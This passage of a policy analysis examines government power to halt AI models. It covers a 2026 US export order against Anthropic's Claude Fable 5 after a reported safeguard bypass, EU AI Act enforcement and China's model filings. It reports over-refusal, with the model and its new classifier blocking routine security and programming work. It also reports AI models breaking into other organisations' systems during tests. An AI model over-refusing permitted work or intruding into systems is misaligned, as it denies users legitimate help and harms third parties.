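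Kalra and Groves, also at RAND, tried to measure the harm from excessive caution in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared futures in which the United States allows driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with futures in which it waits until they are nearly perfect. Early deployment saved more lives in almost every case, and over decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. The cars also improved faster because they were on the road. Waymo's figure is far above the 10% that the study used for early deployment.

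But the argument applies only once someone has established that a car is 10% safer, and companies aren't the best judges of that. In April 2023 Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. Six months later one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The figure may well have been accurate, but a million miles is too few to show how software handles rare events. Waymo has much stronger evidence only because regulators let it build a record in stages, starting with a small fleet in a few places.

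The RAND model also leaves out public backlash. Cruise's passengers lost their service entirely after one crash and a misleading meeting with regulators, so a permit system that catches faults early may allow more driverless miles in the long run than one that intervenes only after a scandal.

Waymo's 82% figure is a good reason not to suspend its city service over the construction zones. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in November 2025 and most of its 270 million miles come from ordinary streets. Human drivers also crash less per mile on freeways, so the cars have fewer injuries to prevent there. Barring Waymo from freeways does send its cars on longer routes through junctions and past pedestrians. But road workers in a closed lane have no protection from a car that doesn't recognise the closure, and according to the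 DMV, Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the fault.

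## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued a letter that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market after three days of availability. No state law on frontier AI gives officials the power to do this, and Congress had not created such a power, so the department relied on export law.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards preventing the public from using those abilities.

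Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the timeline:

- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 12 June: The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all users worldwide.
- 26 June: The government let Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100.
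- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 went back on sale around the world.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It did not bar Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Its older models stayed on sale.

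### A licence requirement that arrives by letter

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains the order's likely legal basis. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but Commerce can instead send a company an "is informed" letter that requires it to get a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

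The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country.

It is less clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The answer depends on what the government thinks a company is exporting:

- The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
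- Particular answers might count, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- Any use of the model at all would justify the whole order, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them that far.

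Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that already exists, so the House's vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked it. Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it, and the controls ended after 18 days, far sooner than courts usually decide such questions.

Even if Anthropic had been able to leave the models on for Americans, the order would have been a poor way to keep them from foreigners. The think tank R Street points out that users can easily disguise their location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. If so, the order was in practice a stop order.

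### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon presumably had little to gain from exaggerating.

In the government's account, Anthropic put its product before safety. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave users Mythos's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). They also said they had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A person close to the company said instead that officials provided no details on their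 first call, that they asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic then tested other models on the software from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

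Anthropic was testing its own defence, so its results deserve some suspicion. But the models it used were already on the market, which makes a false claim risky. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Officials have not published evidence for their stronger claim, so Anthropic is more likely than they are to be right about how dangerous the bypass was.

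Even so, Anthropic may not have responded well. It could have withdrawn Fable 5 for a day or two while it investigated, with modest losses. By Anthropic's account, though, its only basis for doing so would have been a phone call without details. If a company always agreed to such requests, officials could stop its products without writing a letter.

Part of the disagreement is about how to decide when a model needs controls. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't. Under a capability approach, it acts whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability approach, because no one can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting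 for proof may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

If Anthropic's tests are right, neither approach justifies an order against Fable 5 alone. The incremental-risk approach would leave it on sale, and the capability approach would require controls on GPT-5.5 as well. Singling out Fable 5 makes sense only if the bypass unlocked Mythos.

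### The new filter and its false alarms

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

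The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people when attackers are rare. If one programming request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each attacker it stops. Some of those would come from people who repair software flaws, and security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much of their routine work.

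When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws. If those results are accurate, the fix makes defenders' work harder and does little to stop attackers. The fix did give both sides a way to end the dispute.

### What happened to Anthropic's rivals

The order is strong evidence that the US government can stop a leading AI developer. Commerce needed only a letter, and Anthropic complied the same evening, although Koonin doubted that a supervisor of AI companies could have the leverage of a bank supervisor. Anthropic could not move abroad overnight, and it was preparing to go public. It also kept the model's weights on servers it controlled, so switching off access was enough to take the model offline.

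But the order applied to only one company, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In the example of developers A and B, a rule that covers only A gives B the advantage. It is unclear how many customers moved to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's older models remained available as a substitute, and 19 days is a short time for a business to change suppliers. Bove thinks the market was much the same after both models returned as it had been before.

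The effect on OpenAI's next release is easier to see. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

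OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview with about 20 partners the next day. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The approval criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default", as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

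OpenAI was already discussing the release with the administration before the order against Anthropic, so the order may not have caused the delay. But seeing its main rival lose its best product would have given OpenAI a good reason to agree to a request from the administration.

For a few weeks, the government slowed the two leading American developers at about the same time. That supports the absent-oversight view more than the race argument, because OpenAI did not rush GPT-5.6 to the public when Claude Fable 5 went offline. The delays were short, though, and did not apply to developers abroad. Vetting customers also could not prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

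### Voluntary access under the June executive order

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it and became "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

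A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for that period, while some in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing them.

R Street calls the Fable 5 letter the regime that the executive order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the result, but the letter did not necessarily violate the order. The order's clause on licences limits only what agencies may do under its own section, and another clause preserves their existing legal powers, which included Commerce's power over exports.

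Early access might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the US and British governments and several private organisations for weeks before the launch, and that their testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The US government then acted on a single new report three days after release. Tests can't settle whether a model may go on sale unless the developer and the government have agreed beforehand which results would block the sale.

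Officials also described their own role inconsistently. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, in an Axios report on the clearance of GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "[n]o such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026).

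### Favouritism and arbitrary power

The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. When the export letter arrived, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

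R Street concludes that Commerce applied export controls selectively to a company the administration disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that spite wasn't the only motive, because the administration had no such feud with OpenAI. But OpenAI got a request and a managed preview, while Anthropic got an order that shut its models down the same evening. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fared better because it had cooperated earlier or because officials preferred it.

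Arbitrary enforcement also weakens deterrence, as the example with A and B shows. Against a rival that tests, a developer earns 14 by shipping early and 10 by testing, and so far only early shippers have risked a penalty. Suppose instead that the authority punishes early shippers with probability p₁ and careful developers with probability p₀. Testing is then the better choice only if

(p₁ − p₀) × F > 4.

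If p₁ is 0.3 and careful developers are never punished, the penalty F must be a little over 13. If careful developers also face a 0.2 chance of punishment, F must exceed 40. At that penalty, a developer that tests can expect to earn only 2 of its original 10. If the two probabilities are equal, no penalty is large enough, because care doesn't change the risk of punishment. A developer that wants to lower that risk would do better to spend its money on good relations with officials.

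A few days before the order, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a frontier model if a third-party assessment found "unacceptable risks". He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, Anthropic called for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". When the models came back online, it added that the rules should apply equally to every frontier developer.

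An outside assessment would have helped in June, because someone other than Anthropic or the administration could have checked whether weaker models did the same as Fable 5. It would not have removed politics altogether, because officials would still have chosen which models to have assessed, and a government that appointed the assessors could choose sympathetic ones.

### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three major bills before it that would give the Commerce Department clearer powers over frontier models, but none had become law. The voluntary White House accord does not give the department those powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

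| | When somebody checks the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on Fable 5 | After release, on an outside report | Yes, by requiring a licence |
| June executive order | Before release, if the developer agrees | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Continuously, through private assessors, for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, through private assessors | Yes, by withholding approval |
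| SAFE AI Act | Before internal or public deployment, by government evaluators | Yes |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protections against abuse, at least in the July version described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by almost the same threshold of casualties or damage as in California's SB 53. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

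Under those rules, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic about the problem and give the company a chance to fix it, unless the danger was too immediate to allow that. Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks, so Fable 5 might never have gone offline. The bill also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid that limit by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

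The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with revenue of $1 billion a month, a single violation lasting a month could cost about 30% of that month's revenue, while California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.1% of it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Like California's permits for driverless cars, it would put the burden of proof on the company. But because every release would need officials' consent, they would have more chances to favour some companies than under an emergency power. Requiring officials to meet deadlines and give written grounds for refusal would limit that.

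The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which could catch dangers like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That power would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the government could stop a model without the standards meant to guide the decision, much as in June.

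None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them and let the government block unsafe models.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As in Illinois, developers could pay their own evaluators only if the fee did not depend on the result.

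*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft's threshold is almost the same as the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic did not set an unusually high one to protect itself. Even so, if Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale under the draft. A high threshold prevents arbitrary orders, but it also requires officials to show that a disaster is imminent before they can act, and in June they and Anthropic could not agree on what the model had done.

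## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed requirements

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to call on a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the market in all 27 member states, and to fine the developer if it refuses. The US Congress is still debating such a power. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

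The Act contains two relevant checkpoints. One applies before a company may sell AI systems with sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The Union postponed this checkpoint less than a week before most of it was due to begin. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and the Union started enforcing it on schedule.

### Checks before a high-risk system goes on sale

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces, hiring, grading exams, scoring borrowers or policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under the European laws listed in Annex I. The company that develops the system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements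 on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

The provider often does the assessment itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the text of the rule from before this year's amendments, there are three routes:

- For every listed use except biometrics, the provider checks its own system and no outsider takes part.
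- For biometric systems, the provider may check itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards. If the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't followed them, it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved.
- For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, which may involve a notified body.

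Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment. The provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documents against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe.

A company that sells hiring software in Europe will therefore assess its own software. New York City requires an outside auditor, but its rule, unlike the European one, sets no requirements that a system can fail. National authorities can later inspect the documents, order the system off the market and fine the provider. But they would have to spot a bad self-assessment among many that look alike on paper. Where a notified body must assess a biometric system, the provider may usually choose which one, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

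### Duties on the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. The developer does not need anyone's approval before releasing the model.

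For the first year nobody could enforce the duties. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, now has four main powers:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies.
- Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code.
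- Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it.
- It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request made under the third power. For a company with revenue of $1 billion a month, the maximum fine is $360 million, or 36% of a month's revenue. California can fine the same company $1 million for a violation. If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying the European maximum, a breach would have to be worth more than $36 million to be profitable.

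These powers rest on published law, unlike the American letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline. A developer knows its duties and can challenge a fine in court. The Commission also has more discretion than the bills before Congress would give American officials, because Article 93 allows it to seek a model's withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate", without showing that a disaster is imminent.

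### What the AI Office has done so far

As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had sent requests for information but had not opened a formal investigation, restricted a model or fined anyone under these powers.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The requests included questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the Union, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

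A second set concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), retelling a report by Euronews, says the AI Office asked for more because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some headlines called this an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

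The companies have a serious defence because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act extends that far. The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe at the time. It looks much stronger for the unreleased model that also took part. If the companies are right, the European rules, like a sales permit, would not cover a developer's most dangerous tests.

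The Act did not give officials much warning either. Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped steer it through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the Union under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may have been about timing. California's officials, by contrast, decided that the event did not have to be reported.

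Four months without a fine is not surprising for a new regulator, and the rules on how to run evaluations and fining proceedings entered into force only on 10 August. The small staff is a bigger worry. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help most with internal deployment.

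### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A national regulator in Europe had already acted much faster. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It issued the emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

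The service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. By then OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data to train its models, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and added a way to request the deletion of false information. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. These changes were modest, and a child could easily lie about their age. But OpenAI made them within a month, for a single country, when it could have left the Italian market to its competitors.

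In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

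ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that OpenAI had no establishment in the Union when the breach happened, but had opened one in Ireland before the Garante decided on the fine. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company is based normally leads cross-border cases.

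The AI Act should avoid that trap for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces those rules. But stopping a service will still be faster than punishing a company. The emergency order changed OpenAI's conduct within weeks, while the fine came to nothing three years after the breach. A developer deciding whether to break a rule will therefore care a lot about whether the regulator can stop its product before any dispute over a fine is settled.

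### The postponement of the high-risk requirements

The requirements for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the Union's main report on competitiveness, called for a halt to the next stage of high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

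On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* lists a gradual start, legal certainty and lower compliance burdens, particularly for smaller companies, among the proposal's aims. More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the wider package, which also covered privacy law. They called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the Union's history and said the Commission was passing off deregulation as technical tidying.

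The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the member states adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The delay will have effects beyond those dates because the requirements mostly exempt systems already on the market. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without a conformity assessment until the design changes significantly, but a tool first sold in January 2028 must comply from the start. This gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline, which a checkpoint is supposed to discourage. Software changes often, so many exemptions may be short. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or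 not their design changes.

### Missing standards or competition between states

One objection to the absent-oversight view is that governments compete too. If each government fears that strict rules will send investment elsewhere, this competition will prevent a regulator from being created or weaken one that exists. The postponement looks like an example, since lawmakers delayed the rules after industry complained about competitiveness.

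Another explanation, given in the Regulation itself, is that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late, so keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. A standard turns a vague duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into something an engineer can test. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing them. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight member states had reported a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so.

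This explanation is credible because the Commission first proposed to tie the start date to the standards. Under that proposal, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes, the Annex III requirements would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The Commission would not have needed this link if it had simply wanted to please industry.

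The treatment of general-purpose models supports the same conclusion. The executives had also asked for a pause in the rules for these models, where competition with American and Chinese developers is fiercest. But a code of practice explaining how to comply was ready by July 2025, and the rules went ahead on time. The Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's powers over systems that developers build on their own models, such as many chatbots, and its officials may now enter business premises and seal records. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

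Missing standards don't fully explain the delay, however. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, and it hadn't done so. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still "upcoming" when negotiators reached their deal, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Lawmakers could also have let the duties begin and delayed the fines by a year, as they had for general-purpose models. Instead they dropped the link to the standards and fixed the start at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gives companies certainty, but finishing the standards early will not bring the requirements forward.

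Late standards were probably the main reason the August date could not be kept, while worry about competitiveness helps explain why lawmakers chose the longest delay on offer. The two causes are hard to separate, because a government that fears for its industry may be slow to appoint the people who will inspect it. Diplomatic pressure from Washington, which has complained about European digital rules, is a third possible cause.

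The Act creates less of a competitive disadvantage than the rule in the example of developers A and B, which covered only A. Foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the Union will have to meet the same requirements as European ones. Suppose that compliance costs €500,000 per vendor, and that a European and an American vendor each sell €5 million of hiring software in Europe. If the American vendor sells another €45 million elsewhere, the cost is 1% of its revenue, compared with 10% for a European vendor with no other customers. European companies can therefore still be at a disadvantage, though this has as much to do with their size as with where they are based.

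So far, the European case is evidence against the strong form of the rejoinder, that competition makes it impossible for a state to create or keep a regulator. It fits better with a weaker form, that competition delays and softens the rules. December 2027 should provide a cleaner test. If the standards and national authorities are ready by then, lawmakers won't be able to justify postponing the requirements again by saying they aren't.

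## China's registration of AI services and the problem of rivals abroad

Worry about foreign competitors helped delay Europe's rules for high-risk systems. In the United States, the same worry centres on China. The objection is that a country that requires its developers to pass a safety check loses its lead to a country that doesn't, and then has to live with whatever its rival builds. This is the case of developers A and B, with B in another country where A's regulator has no authority.

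Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to submit public AI services to a regulator, which can keep a service offline until it is satisfied. No American law requires frontier developers to do the same. The objection about rivals abroad assumes that China lets its developers race unchecked, which *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls a fallacy.

### How a chatbot gets approval in China

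China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

A service needs a security assessment and an official filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That sounds like a description of social networks, but officials apply it to nearly all public chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The pseudonymous author interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, who said that the procedure kept changing. It went roughly as follows:

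1. The company assesses its service against official requirements. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, it could do this itself or hire an outside assessor.
2. It submits a report to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
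3. It gives officials accounts so that they can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
4. When the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the company can launch.

An application that merely calls a model somebody else has filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

Scholars disagree about whether China's registration system amounts to a licence, but Bit Wise concludes that officials can block a model they don't like, which makes it a permit in practice. The system is stricter in one respect than Europe's self-assessments or the audits Illinois will require, because officials test the model themselves before the public can use it. It is also opaque. No company formally fails, since it can always adjust its model and reapply, and the government publishes only accepted filings, so outsiders can't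 tell how many models officials have held back or why.

Registration seems to take a few months. Officials in Beijing, where companies have filed more models than in any other city, put the average at two months in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, estimates three to six months for the full procedure.

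### What the tests measure

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard for the assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and calls for companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them.

| Type of risk | Number of risks | Minimum questions on each |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", for example by inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting violence | 8 | 50 |
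| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical ones | 2 | 20 |

Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system and history, a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids those subjects altogether.

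Fixed pass marks are easier to apply than Anthropic's vague thresholds, because a company can count its wrong answers. But a model can pass even if it fails completely on a few risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes three risks with 50 questions each. A model that answered all 150 of those questions badly and the rest well would score about 92.5% and pass, unless officials noticed the pattern in their own tests.

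That tolerance would be far too high for questions about weapons, because a model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions still answers one in 20, and someone looking for instructions can keep asking.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the standard. They know the technology, but a standard that companies help to write may simply require what they already do.

### Enforcement and the pace of releases

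By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications already online must display the name and number of the model they use. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) reports that these services have more than 700 million users.

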